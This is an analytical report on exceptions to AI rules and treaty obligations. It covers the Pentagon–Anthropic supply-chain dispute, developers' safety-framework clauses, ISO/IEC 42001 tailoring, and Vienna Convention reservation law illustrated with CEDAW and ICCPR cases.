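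When the British armed forces are exempt from a safety law, the defence ministry's policy is to achieve results at least as good as the law would require, so far as is reasonably practicable. The American waiver has no equivalent. If State B adopted this policy under the invented testing rule, its defence ministry would be exempt from the civilian test but would have to run an equally demanding one of its own. The weakness is that the British ministry largely decides what is practicable, and its safety regulator is part of the ministry.

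### Anthropic's two limits

The American dispute began on 9 January 2026, when Hegseth told his department to require suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused contract changes that would have let the Pentagon use Claude in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance within the United States. The government refused to accept any restrictions.

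The Arms Control Association calls the Pentagon's action against Anthropic in February and March unprecedented and coercive. The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers whose products might endanger government systems. The designation restricts the use of Anthropic's products in defence work well beyond the contract in dispute.

NSPM-11 turned the government's position into general policy in June. It requires national security agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system on which US forces depend, prevent its use, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. In *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*, Freedberg (2026) interprets the memorandum as a response to the dispute.

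The memorandum also tells agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, as far as the law permits. Agency heads may set up a waiver process for companies they still need. The terms of this waiver are stricter in several ways than those for an autonomous weapon:

| | Waiver of the autonomous weapons review | Waiver to keep a non-compliant supplier |
|---|---|---|
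| Who grants it? | The deputy secretary of defense | The agency, under a process its head sets up |
| On what ground? | Urgent military need | The relationship is necessary for national security |
| How long can it last? | No limit in the directive | One year at most |
| Who must hear of it? | Congressional defense committees, within 30 days | Two presidential advisers, within 30 days |
| Are other safeguards required? | Testing and legal review continue under other rules | Risk reduction and closer oversight |

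The Pentagon must set an end date when it grants a waiver to keep a disfavoured supplier, but not when it waives the review of a weapon. The memorandum does not specify whether an agency can renew the supplier waiver after a year.

Anthropic challenged the government in two courts, with opposite results. In August a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld another by two votes to one. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (November 2026), reports that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk.

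The two designations rest on different laws, so both rulings can stand at once. A victory in California does not free Anthropic from the designation that the appeals court upheld. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, October 2026). The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

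### Who should limit lawful military use?

The government's case is based on accountability. Voters can remove a president and Congress can question a general, but they have less power over a company's managers. In practice, if five suppliers each set their own limits, a commander would have to know which company's model a system was using before giving an order. A supplier that could switch off a model during an operation might also put soldiers in danger.

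Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in February that current AI models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. He also argued that surveillance law has not caught up with AI, which can assemble scattered, individually harmless data into a detailed picture of a person's life. If that is right, a lawful use of AI can still do serious harm.

A promise to use AI only lawfully leaves the Pentagon in control of some of the most important limits. The law of war applies to every weapon, but US law has no general ban on autonomous ones. The most specific American limits on them are in Directive 3000.09, which the deputy secretary of defense can waive and the Pentagon can rewrite. Anthropic's contract terms would have stayed in place even if the Pentagon had done either, which helps explain why the company wanted them and the Pentagon did not.

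These terms would have worked more like a national caveat than an exemption. A commander who did not know about them could have planned an operation that relied on a system unavailable for it.

The dispute mixes two kinds of control. A supplier can refuse to sell a model for certain uses yet have no technical means of interfering with it once it is in place. The appeals court's reasoning, as the law firm describes it, concerns the supplier's influence over the model, so it gives less support to the broader claim that a supplier should not be able to negotiate limits at all. The two kinds of control can be hard to separate in practice, because a company may train a model to refuse some requests, and a refusal during an operation would look to a commander much like interference by the supplier.

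OpenAI, by contrast, announced an agreement at the end of February that let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes. OpenAI said the agreement still ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons. But the published limit on weapons applied where law, regulation or department policy required human control, so it could shrink if the department relaxed its policy. OpenAI replied that the contract referred to the laws and policies as they stood at the time, so later changes would not weaken it. Under that reading, the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 would continue to apply as a contract term even if the department changed the directive, although only OpenAI and the Pentagon could enforce it.

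### Exceptions in companies' own rules

Developers also write exceptions into the rules they set for themselves. Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should behave and why, covers the company's mainline, general-access models. In the version published in January 2026, Anthropic says it has some models for specialised uses that do not fully fit the constitution, but it does not list them or explain how their rules differ. Readers therefore cannot tell from the constitution whether a model built for a government customer follows it. The exception does not prove such a model is less safe. Anthropic's refusal to drop its two limits shows that a company can restrict military use by contract as well as by training.

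Some safety frameworks contain an exception for competition. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, which sets safeguards for dangerous capabilities, OpenAI said that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it would not meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. OpenAI has been rewriting its safety rules since August 2026, so it may change or remove this clause.

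Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once had a similar clause in a footnote. It allowed the company to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection, on the reasoning that Anthropic would then add little to the total risk. In February 2026 Anthropic adopted a version that separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, which makes the dependence on rivals part of the policy's structure.

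The argument for such clauses is that a careful developer gains little by holding back if the danger is already in the world, and may lose customers and influence to a careless one. But the clauses also make each developer's safeguards depend on the least careful competitor. If one company releases a model with weak protection and a second lowers its own in response, a third can cite both to justify doing the same. OpenAI's promise to stay stricter than the rival would slow this process, but each company judges for itself whether it has kept such a promise. A public announcement at least lets others see that the exception is in use.

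### Tailoring under ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard, lets an organisation omit controls as a routine, documented step. An annex lists 38 controls on matters such as data quality, impact assessment and dealings with suppliers. The organisation first assesses its risks and decides which controls it needs. It then compares its choice with the annex to check that it has not missed any necessary controls. Finally, it writes a "statement of applicability", in which it gives its reasons for including or omitting each control.

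A company that buys a finished AI model and never trains one can leave out a control on collecting training data and explain that it collects none. If it leaves out impact assessments because they take too long, an outside auditor should reject that reason and can refuse certification. The company cannot leave out the risk assessment, internal audits or management reviews, because the standard itself requires them of every certified organisation.

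But the organisation also chooses the boundaries of the management system. A firm with a civilian and a defence division could certify only the civilian one. The certificate's scope would show the omission, but the firm would not have to justify each missing control. It also does not have to publish its statement of applicability. A customer needs to see both the certificate and the statement to know what the certificate means.

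### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on 29 September 2026, accepting voluntary commitments about their own conduct. According to Reuters (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, December 2026), they agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

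These duties fall on developers, not on the agencies that use their models. An auditor might find that a company tested a model properly before delivering it to the Pentagon, but the audit would not show whether the Pentagon then connected the model to a weapon or waived the review of that weapon. The minimum standards could still matter for military AI if they require auditors to examine the versions that companies build for classified work. If the standards leave those versions out, a developer could pass its audit while some of its most sensitive products went unexamined.

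## How does treaty law decide which reservations are acceptable?

A reservation is unacceptable if the treaty forbids it or if it is incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose. But a single authority seldom decides what is compatible. Each party usually judges for itself, and a party that raises no objection for a year counts as having accepted the reservation. Because a reservation changes what a state owes to other states, those states have more say in it than in a waiver inside a government or company, though often only slightly more.

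### The rule of unanimous consent

In the early twentieth century, a state that wanted to join a treaty with a reservation generally needed the consent of every other party. Lawyers treated the reservation like a new offer in contract negotiations, binding only on those who agreed to it.

The League of Nations, the predecessor of the United Nations, endorsed this rule in 1927. Austria had signed a 1925 convention on opium and other drugs with a reservation that left out some of the convention's trade controls. According to *Dissenting Opinion of Judges Guerrero, Sir Arnold McNair, Read, Hsu Mo* (1951), a League committee studied the case and concluded that a reservation needs every party's consent, as it would have if Austria had proposed it during the negotiations. The UN took over the practice.

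Requiring unanimous acceptance protected the agreed text but could be very slow. Hungary joined the 1926 Slavery Convention with a reservation in April 1927, and in August 1930 it was still waiting for replies from 14 states. Governments in the Americas used a more flexible system, in which a state that made a reservation became a party in its relations with the states that accepted it.

### The 1951 opinion on the Genocide Convention

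The UN General Assembly approved the Genocide Convention in December 1948 without an article on reservations. By the end of 1950 eight states had proposed 18 reservations, including one from each state on Article IX, which sends disputes to the International Court of Justice. Some governments objected to the reservations, and the General Assembly asked the Court whether a state could be a party while keeping a reservation that some parties accepted and others rejected.

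The International Court of Justice's *Advisory Opinion on Reservations to the Convention on Genocide* (1951) held, by seven votes to five, that a state could be a party despite some other parties' objections to its reservation, if the reservation was compatible with the convention's object and purpose. The opinion accepts that unanimity is valuable as a principle but gives several reasons for relaxing it. The General Assembly had drafted the text through a series of majority votes, so a state that lost a vote might need a reservation to join. Several delegates had announced before the final vote that their governments would need one. The convention was also meant for the whole world, so shutting a state out over a minor reservation would narrow the convention's reach and weaken its moral authority.

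The majority also thought the Genocide Convention was a poor match for a contract, because states joined it for a common humanitarian purpose and not to exchange advantages. But the judges reasoned that the parties could not have meant to sacrifice the convention's object to "a vain desire to secure as many participants as possible". Compatibility with that object therefore limited both the freedom to make reservations and the freedom to object to them.

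Each state was to apply the test "individually and from its own standpoint", so one state could treat the reserving state as a party to the treaty while another did not.

Four of the five dissenting judges, Guerrero and three colleagues, doubted in a joint opinion that the test could work. They asked whether the object and purpose of the Genocide Convention was only to repress genocide, or whether it also included the articles on trials, extradition and the Court's jurisdiction, to which states had made reservations.

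The dissenters also feared that it would be unclear who was a party. The convention needed 20 ratifications to enter into force. If one of the 20 came with a disputed reservation, some governments would consider the convention in force and others would not. A court could settle the question, but all eight reserving states had made reservations about the article that allowed such disputes to be taken to court. The dissenters expected the new rule to encourage reservations, and would rather have lost a member than let it join on terms that existing parties had refused.

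The dissenters were largely right about the uncertainty, and the majority admitted that the disadvantages were "real". Both groups also saw that drafters could avoid the problem by including an article on reservations. The Council of Europe's AI convention has such an article, which allows only the reservation for federal states.

### Articles 19 to 23 of the Vienna Convention

The Court limited its answer to the Genocide Convention, but governments later made compatibility the general test in the United Nations' Vienna Convention. Article 19 bars a reservation in three situations:

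- The treaty prohibits it.
- The treaty allows only specified reservations, and this is not one of them.
- The treaty does not settle the matter, and the reservation is incompatible with its object and purpose.

The second bar applies to the Council of Europe's AI convention, which allows only the reservations it specifies. A party could not use a reservation to exempt its tax authority, even if every other party thought the exemption harmless. Some arms control treaties prohibit all reservations, so the first bar applies to them.

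Under Article 20, a state is treated as accepting a reservation if it does not object within 12 months of learning of it or by the date it joins the treaty, whichever is later. If State B is already a party and learns of a reservation on 1 March 2027, it has until 1 March 2028 to object. Under the International Law Commission's 2011 guide, which the Centre for International Law reproduces, an acceptance is final, and a late objection lacks some of the effects of a timely one.

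Under the Vienna Convention, a state that makes a reservation normally becomes a party to the treaty as soon as one other state accepts the reservation, and a year of silence can count as acceptance. Under the League's rule, a single refusal could keep the reserving state out.

For some treaties among a small number of states, every party must still accept a reservation. This rule applies when the size of the group and the purpose of the treaty show that each state agreed to be bound only because all the others would apply the whole text. A treaty among the four or five states with the most advanced AI might qualify, especially if each had agreed to limit its own systems only because its rivals would do the same. A reservation to the founding treaty of an international organisation usually needs the organisation's approval.

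An objection does not stop the treaty from entering into force between the two states unless the objecting state definitely says that it does. In 1951 the Court had assumed that an objection would normally prevent the treaty from applying between them. The change weakened objections but also made them easier to make, since a government can now register its disapproval without giving up a treaty relationship.

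Under Article 21, an accepted reservation changes the duties that the reserving and accepting states owe each other, to the same extent for both. If a state objects but keeps treaty relations with the reserving state, the provisions covered by the reservation do not apply between the two, to the extent of the reservation. The duties among the other parties do not change in either case.

Under Article 22, a state can withdraw its reservation at any time without anyone's consent, and the withdrawal takes effect for another state once that state receives notice. A state can withdraw an objection in the same way. Article 23 requires states to put reservations, objections and withdrawals in writing. A state that makes a reservation when signing a treaty must confirm it when ratifying.

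A state risks little by trying a reservation, because under the Commission's guide it is not legally responsible to other states for making an impermissible one.

### What counts as incompatible

The Vienna Convention does not define a treaty's object and purpose. The 2011 guide offers a non-binding test. A reservation is incompatible with the object and purpose if it affects an essential element on which the treaty's "general tenour" depends, and thereby impairs the treaty's reason for existing.

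Suppose the invented testing rule became a treaty. A reservation about the date of the annual report would be compatible with the treaty, but one that let a state test every system after putting it into use would not.

An exemption for defence systems is harder to judge because it affects the essential duty to test but leaves that duty in place for civilian systems. Whether it is acceptable depends on the treaty's purpose. Under the guide, readers determine that purpose in good faith from the treaty's terms, especially its title and preamble, with help from the negotiating record and, where appropriate, the parties' later practice. The exemption probably passes if the preamble mentions only consumer safety, but probably fails if it mentions the danger of catastrophic accidents with any powerful AI system, military or civilian.

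A separate guideline covers reservations about monitoring and disputes. These reservations are not automatically incompatible with a treaty, but they are incompatible if the provision concerned is essential to the treaty's reason for existing, or if the treaty's purpose is to set up the monitoring that the state wants to escape. A state could probably join the testing treaty while refusing to let a court hear disputes about it. It could not join a treaty that exists only to let countries inspect each other's AI laboratories and then refuse all inspectors.

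The guide also requires a state to word its reservation clearly enough for others to understand it and assess whether it is compatible with the treaty. A reservation such as "State A will not test systems that select or attack targets" meets this requirement because other governments can tell what it covers. They could not tell from "State A will apply this treaty consistently with its national security" whether State A will test a model that schedules army lorries.

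There is more agreement about vague reservations than about most of this subject. The Human Rights Committee's *CCPR General Comment No. 24* (1994) requires a reservation to name a particular provision and state its precise scope. The Committee, which monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, was worried because 46 of the Covenant's 127 parties had made 150 reservations between them. States that accepted only what their own laws already required especially concerned it. It also asked states to consider the combined effect of their reservations, since several modest ones can together leave a treaty with little effect.

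The United States' *Observations on General Comment No. 24 (52)* (1995), which is otherwise very critical of the Committee, agrees that a state may not subordinate the Covenant to the whole unspecified range of its national law. But it defends narrow reservations that preserve a particular law. It argues that a government that checks its laws carefully before joining may well make more such reservations than one that does not intend to change anything.

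### Who judges validity?

If every state judges for itself, states can disagree about whether a reservation is valid. A court or expert committee could make one decision for all of them, but it has only the powers states have given it.

The European Court of Human Rights had such powers in Belilos v. Switzerland. A police board in Lausanne had fined Marlène Belilos for taking part in an unauthorised demonstration, and she complained that she had not had a full hearing before an independent court. Switzerland relied on a declaration limiting the right to such a hearing, which it had made when it ratified the European Convention on Human Rights. The Convention prohibited general reservations and required any reservation to include a brief statement of the national law concerned. In 1988 the Court decided that the declaration counted as a reservation and failed both requirements.

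Switzerland had accepted the Court's authority to give binding judgments, but states had not given the Human Rights Committee the same authority. The Committee nevertheless concluded in 1994 that it "necessarily" had to determine whether reservations were compatible with the Covenant. It made a strong practical argument that it cannot examine a state's compliance without knowing which duties the state has. It added that governments object only occasionally and often do not explain the legal consequences of their objections, so their silence is poor evidence that a reservation is acceptable.

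Three governments replied in 1995. The United States pointed out that the Covenant's drafters had deliberately chosen not to let the Committee give binding interpretations. France's *Observations of States parties under article 40, paragraph 5, of the Covenant* (1995) was the most restrictive reply, holding that only the states that made the treaty may decide whether a reservation is compatible, unless the treaty provides otherwise.

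The United Kingdom's *Observations on General Comment No. 24 (52)* (1995) took a middle position. The British government argued that the Committee could form a view on a reservation when its work required one, but that this view could settle the question only if all the parties had agreed in advance to be bound by it. The government also conceded that a compatibility test is uncertain without an objective way to apply it, much as the dissenting judges had argued in 1951.

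Under the 2011 guide, a court's finding on a reservation binds the parties to the case if the court's decisions are binding. A monitoring body's assessment has no more legal force than the document that contains it, though the reserving state must consider it. This is close to the British position. If the drafters of an AI treaty want a single answer on whether a defence exemption is acceptable, they have to give somebody the power to decide.

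### The dispute over severance

Disagreement is sharper over what happens after a reservation is found invalid. In Belilos, the European Court of Human Rights severed Switzerland's reservation, leaving the country bound by the European Convention without it, because Switzerland plainly regarded itself as bound whether or not the reservation was valid. The Human Rights Committee went further and treated severance as the normal result.

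All three governments objected that a state cannot owe a duty it has expressly refused. France argued that a reservation is a condition of the state's consent, so if the condition is invalid, the consent is too, and the state is not a party. The United States called its reservations "integral parts of its consent" and warned that striking out any of them could nullify its whole ratification.

The United Kingdom thought that a state with a fundamentally incompatible reservation was not a party to the treaty until it withdrew the reservation. It accepted that severance might sometimes help, but only a kind that removed both the reservation and the part of the treaty it applied to. It also feared that the Committee's approach would discourage states from ratifying human rights treaties or lead existing parties to leave.

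These positions would produce very different results under the testing treaty. Suppose a state with 20 powerful AI systems exempts its five military ones, and a court finds the exemption invalid. In the French view, the state is not a party to the treaty and owes no tests. In the Committee's view, it owes tests on all 20 systems. Under the British kind of severance, it would probably owe tests on 15, as if the exemption had been valid.

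Each of these results has a drawback. The French view respects consent, but a state that wanted to exempt a quarter of its systems ends up with no duty to test any of them. Severance protects the treaty, but the state's parliament may have approved it only because of the exemption. The British version avoids both problems by giving the state what it asked for, which removes much of the reason for finding the reservation invalid.

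Under the International Law Commission's 2011 guide, an invalid reservation has no legal effect, whether or not anyone objected to it. The state is presumed to be bound by the treaty without the reservation unless it intended otherwise. The state can declare at any time that it does not accept being bound on those terms, but should do so within 12 months if a monitoring body finds the reservation invalid. The Cambridge International Law Journal's *Habemus guidam* notes that this reverses the usual presumption in common-law countries, where the state would be out of the treaty. According to a United Nations record of a 2010 meeting, one advantage of the approach was that it needed no special rule for human rights treaties. It could therefore also apply to an AI treaty.

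The presumption works best with states that value membership more than their reservation, as Switzerland did. A military power could defeat it by adding one sentence to its ratification that makes its consent conditional on the defence exemption. If a court then found the exemption invalid, that state would no longer be a party to the treaty.

### A testing treaty with four parties

Suppose four states join the testing treaty, each with 15 civilian and five defence systems. This time State A makes a reservation excluding its defence systems from testing. State B stays silent for 12 months. State C objects but keeps its treaty relations with A. State D objects and declares that the treaty will not apply between itself and A. Assume for now that the reservation is valid and that the ordinary rule of reciprocity applies.

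| Pair | Is the treaty in force between them? | Do they owe each other tests of civilian systems? | Do they owe each other tests of defence systems? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | Yes | Yes | No |
| A and C | Yes | Yes | No |
| A and D | No | No | No |
| B and C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B and D | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| C and D | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The rows for B and C are the same because A owes both the same tests, even though B accepted the reservation by doing nothing and C wrote a formal objection. The objection puts C's disagreement on record, which may embarrass A or influence a court, but A still owes C no tests of defence systems.

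C might even end up worse off than B if A's reservation changed the duty instead of excluding it. Suppose A promised to test its defence systems within 90 days after putting them into use. A would owe B these late tests. Under the guide, C's objection would prevent the modified duty from applying between A and C, and the original duty would not apply to the defence systems either, so A would not owe C any tests of those systems.

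C could strengthen its objection by also excluding a related part of the treaty from its relations with A. If the treaty also required parties to share the results of their defence tests, C might refuse to share its results with A. The guide permits this only if the two provisions have a sufficient link and the exclusion does not defeat the treaty's object and purpose between the two states. A would then have 12 months to reject treaty relations with C altogether.

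D's refusal changes more on paper. D can no longer complain under the treaty if A skips a civilian test, and A cannot complain if D does. But A still owes its civilian tests to B and C, so it will presumably carry them out. B, C and D must still test their defence systems because they owe those tests to one another.

If everyone complies, A tests 15 systems and the other three test 20 each, so 75 of the 80 systems are tested. The total would be the same if C and D had not objected. The objections affect who can hold A to its promises, but the last five systems will be tested under this treaty only if A withdraws its reservation, or if the reservation is invalid and A remains bound without it.

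### Why reciprocity has little force

Reciprocity can discourage a reservation about foreign inspectors, but it does little when a duty protects a state's own population. If A had exempted its hospitals instead of its armed forces, the risk would fall mainly on A's patients, and C could respond in kind only by making its own patients less safe.

Under the 2011 guide, a reservation to a duty that is not reciprocal by nature releases only the state that made it. If testing is such a duty, the row for A and B changes, because B still owes A tests of B's defence systems even though A owes B none. This protects more people, but A gives up nothing in return for its exemption.

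The Human Rights Committee argued from this that state objections were the wrong tool for human rights treaties, because states owe the duties in them mainly to individuals. The British government replied that states have their own interests in such treaties, since they bring complaints against one another over the treatment of individuals. Both points apply to AI. An untested weapon could kill people in C, so C has an interest in A's tests. But C has no matching duty it could usefully withhold, and its main remedy is still to complain.

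### Outside treaty law

The United Nations' Vienna Convention applies to treaties, not to political declarations such as the 2023 declaration on military AI. A government could endorse that declaration and announce an exception for submarines. Treaty law would not require the government to notify the other endorsing states, and their silence would have no legal effect. Nor would treaty law require anyone to assess whether the exception was compatible with the declaration's purpose.

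Technical standards are outside these rules too. If a company omits a control from ISO/IEC 42001, other companies that use the standard have no right to object. The rules also do not cover the White House Accord, because companies cannot make treaties of this kind. The Vienna Convention does not cover an unwritten understanding between two presidents either, although it leaves open whether such an agreement has legal force.

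Drafters of a declaration or standard can still borrow from treaty law. They could require every adopter to submit its exemptions in writing, have a secretariat circulate them, and give the other adopters 12 months to respond. They could also learn from C's position and decide in advance what effect an objection has. For example, an objection could suspend the exemption until an agreed panel has reviewed it.

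## Do objections from other states restrain reservations?

Objections sometimes help persuade a state to narrow a reservation, but usually together with other pressures and often after many years. Most of the evidence comes from human rights treaties, because states make and oppose more reservations there than in other fields.

### The convention on discrimination against women

The United Nations' *Convention on the Elimination of All Forms of Discrimination Against Women* (CEDAW) has 189 parties. Of these, 61 maintain reservations or declarations, and 18 others have withdrawn all of theirs. At least 20 states have objected to another party's reservation.

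The most common reservation is also the least controversial. Nearly 40 states refuse to let an arbitrator or the International Court of Justice settle disputes about the convention, and Article 29 expressly allows them to refuse. The serious disagreements are about the reservations that 16 states have to Article 2 and 25 states have to Article 16.

Article 2 requires parties to change laws and customs that discriminate against women. In its objection to a reservation by Niger, Norway called Article 2 the convention's core provision because it was unclear how a state could carry out the other articles while keeping its discriminatory laws. Article 16 requires equality in marriage and family life, including divorce, guardianship of children and property. Canada considers both articles core and rejects reservations to them on any ground, including religion and tradition.

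These counts combine reservations of very different breadth. Lesotho's reservation to Article 2 covers only succession to its throne and chieftainships. Egypt's covers anything in the article that conflicts with Sharia (Islamic law) and does not list the conflicts.

Several states have made reservations about defence or security. Thailand, for example, reserved the right to apply Article 7, on women in public life, only within the limits of its own laws in matters of national security. Germany objected in October 1986 that this was too general, and Thailand no longer has the reservation. The United Kingdom, which joined the same year, excluded acts meant to ensure "the combat effectiveness of the Armed Forces", and that exclusion is still in force. Germany and Mexico were both objecting to other reservations at the time, but neither objected to the British exclusion. They may have found it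 more precise than Thailand's, although it does not specify who decides what combat effectiveness requires.

### Germany's objections of 1985

When Germany joined CEDAW in July 1985, it objected to reservations by six states. Comparing those reservations with the current record shows what has happened to them since.

| State | Provisions covered by the reservations Germany opposed | Provisions still covered |
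|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | 2, 13(a), 16(1)(c) and (f) | 2, 16(1)(c) |
| Brazil | 15(4), 16(1)(a), (c), (g) and (h) | None |
| Egypt | 2, 9(2), 16 | 2, 16 |
| Jamaica | 9(2) | None |
| Mauritius | 11(1)(b) and (d), 16(1)(g) | None |
| South Korea | 9, 16(1)(c), (d), (f) and (g) | 16(1)(g) |

The six states have withdrawn their reservations to 16 of the 21 provisions, but objections may not be the reason. The last withdrawal, by Egypt in January 2008, came about 22 years after Germany objected, and many countries rewrote their family and nationality laws in that time for their own reasons. The reservations to Article 2 remain, and both Egypt and Bangladesh base theirs on Sharia.

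Governments also withdraw reservations that nobody has challenged. Of the 18 states that have withdrawn all their reservations, ten are former communist countries or their successors, such as Bulgaria, Poland and Ukraine. They had rejected the International Court of Justice's role in settling disputes, as the convention allowed, and changed their position around the end of the Cold War.

### Pakistan and the civil and political rights covenant

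Pakistan joined the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights on 23 June 2010 with reservations to nine articles. It would apply several of these articles, including those on the right to life, torture and freedom of religion, only as far as they did not conflict with its constitution and Sharia. It also refused to recognise the Human Rights Committee's authority to monitor it.

Pressure on Pakistan grew about a year later. Amnesty International and the International Commission of Jurists' *Pakistan's Reservations* (2011), published on 23 June, called on the government to withdraw reservations that the two organisations considered legally impermissible. The United Nations received Austria's objection on 24 June and Australia's on 28 June, and many other governments also objected. The Committee told Pakistan that its own power to review parties was essential to the covenant, and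 that it could examine a country even if the government had not submitted a report.

On 20 September 2011, three days before its first report was due, Pakistan withdrew its reservations to seven of the nine articles. It narrowed its reservations to the other two, Article 3 on equality between men and women and Article 25 on participation in public life. Pakistan was still answering the Committee's questions about these two reservations in 2024, in a reply published by the United Nations.

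*Treaty Review Of The International Covenant On Civil And Political Rights*, published by the legal website Courting the Law, gives trade as the reason for the withdrawal. According to the review, the European Union had threatened to keep Pakistan out of GSP Plus, a scheme that lowers tariffs for developing countries that accept a list of international conventions. Pakistan entered the scheme in January 2014, which fits this explanation, but the objections, the Committee's statement and the approaching report would also have put pressure on the government to withdraw.

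Pakistan's record under CEDAW shows that objections alone may not be enough. It joined in 1996 "subject to the provisions" of its constitution. Germany objected in May 1997, as did Austria and others, but Pakistan has kept the condition. Trade pressure does not fully explain the difference either, because the EU scheme also covers CEDAW.

### The Maldives and CEDAW

The Maldives joined CEDAW in July 1993 with a two-part reservation. It promised to comply except where its government might consider a provision contrary to Sharia, which was close to a self-judging exception. It also refused to be bound by anything that required changes to its constitution or laws, which would have let the government keep every discriminatory law it had.

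Several states objected to the reservation, including Austria, Canada, Finland, Germany, Norway and Portugal. Austria and Portugal added that it could not change any party's obligations.

In 1999 the Maldives replaced the general reservation with two specific ones. The first, to Article 7(a), preserved a constitutional rule that kept women from becoming president. The second made Article 16 subject to Sharia. Finland welcomed the greater precision but still found parts of the new text objectionable. Germany denied that the change was even a partial withdrawal.

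Objections probably contributed to the 1999 change, since the new text addressed the complaint that nobody could tell what the old one covered. Domestic reform better explains the later changes. A new constitution in 2008 allowed women to become president, and the government has since withdrawn its reservation to Article 7(a). In February 2020 it also withdrew its reservations to five parts of Article 16, on matters such as choosing a spouse, owning property and child marriage. In its notice, reproduced in the United Nations' *Maldives* (2020), the government explained that new marriage and family laws had made them "obsolete".

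The Maldives still has reservations to four other parts of Article 16, including those on equal rights in marriage and divorce and on the guardianship of children. Over 27 years, it has narrowed its reservation from one that could cover the whole convention to one that covers half of the eight subparagraphs in Article 16(1), so other parties can now see which duties it has not accepted.

### The United States and the covenant

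The United States joined the covenant on civil and political rights in June 1992 with five reservations, which the Senate had made a condition of its approval. One preserved the right to execute people for crimes committed before age 18, which Article 6(5) of the covenant prohibits. Another limited the ban on cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment to what the US Constitution already prohibited.

Eleven European states objected, and in 1995 the Human Rights Committee found these two reservations incompatible with the covenant's object and purpose. The United States kept them. It had less reason than Pakistan to fear losing trade benefits, and a president could not have withdrawn the reservations without disregarding terms set by the Senate.

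A reservation can outlast the conduct it was meant to protect. In *Roper v. Simmons*, in March 2005, the US Supreme Court ruled that executing people for crimes they had committed as minors violated the Constitution. The majority cited international opinion as support but rested its decision on American law. The government then had almost nothing to lose by withdrawing the part of the reservation that covered minors, but it did not do so. The Maldives, by contrast, withdrew its obsolete reservations in 2020.

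A state can later withdraw a reservation that other states objected to. North Korea withdrew its reservation to Article 2(f) of CEDAW in November 2015, more than a decade after at least eight governments objected to it. The withdrawal restored a legal duty to change discriminatory laws and customs, but it does not show that the government has changed any.

### What the statistics show

The Netherlands, Sweden, Germany, Finland and Norway object most often to reservations to human rights treaties. In *Social Power and the Politics of Reservations and Objections*, Eldredge and Shannon (2022) found that objecting states tend to have more social power than the states they criticise. They measured social power by the international organisations that both states belong to.

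*Social Pressure in the International Human Rights Regime* (Boyes, Eldredge and colleagues, 2023) is the broadest study of withdrawals. It covers nine treaties from 1966 to 2014 and records separately each provision to which a state made a reservation. Governments filed 597 objections in that time, an average of 1.8 for each provision with a reservation.

Each objection after the first was associated with a rise of about one percentage point in the likelihood that a state would withdraw its reservation. The difference between facing six objections and facing one was roughly five points, or slightly less because the effect levelled off. The effect is small and suggests that a handful of objections may achieve almost as much as a large campaign.

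Reviews by treaty committees had a stronger association with withdrawals, at about 12 percentage points in the year of the review. But Boyes and colleagues define a state as under review only if it was reviewed in the year it withdrew a reservation. If they applied this definition literally, a state that never withdrew could never count as under review, and the definition would create part of the association.

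The study also accounts for democracy, national human rights institutions and how demanding a provision is, but not for trade pressure. Pakistan's withdrawals in 2011 would therefore count as evidence that objections work, even if tariffs were the main reason for them. UNICEF's *Reservations to CEDAW* is more cautious, accepting that polite outside pressure can work but attributing most withdrawals to a combination of civil society, political change and outside events.

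### The selection problem

Earlier research cited by Boyes and colleagues found that reservations are associated with weaker treaty effects on government behavior. It is hard to know how much of this the reservations cause, because states that make them already differ from states that do not.

For example, suppose ten states join the invented testing treaty. Five already test their defence systems and accept the whole treaty. The other five do not test theirs and have no plans to start, so they enter reservations excluding defence systems. A year later, the first group tests all its defence systems and the second tests none. Someone who looked only at that year might blame the reservations for the gap, although it existed before the treaty.

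The bias can also make reservations look harmless. *Qualified Ratification* (Neumayer, 2005) describes one view, in which reservations are mainly a tool of countries that take human rights seriously. If a careful government excludes one duty and carries out the rest, while a careless one accepts every duty and carries out none, the government with the reservation will have the better record, even though the reservation did not cause the difference.

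*Reserving Rights* (Zvobgo, Sandholtz and Mulesky, 2020) examined ten human rights treaties and found that states were more likely to make reservations to provisions with strong, precise duties that required action at home. States might often have failed to carry out these duties even without reservations.

Boyes and colleagues try to correct for selection with a two-stage model. The first stage estimates which states make reservations, and the second estimates which of those states withdraw them. To separate the stages, the researchers need a factor that affects whether a state makes reservations but affects withdrawal only through that decision. They use the country's legal tradition, such as common law or Islamic law.

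Egypt and Bangladesh give a reason to doubt this choice. If a government made a reservation because of Sharia, that legal tradition may also make the reservation harder to withdraw. However, the main finding does not depend entirely on this choice, because simpler models without the first stage also linked objections and reviews to withdrawals.

### The Nordic formula

An ordinary objection usually leaves the reserving state free of the disputed duty, as the previous section explained. Nordic governments have tried to avoid this result by objecting to a reservation and declaring the whole treaty binding anyway. Norway's objection to Niger's reservations, for example, states that CEDAW applies between the two states "without Niger benefiting from these reservations", which in effect severs the reservations without waiting for a court.

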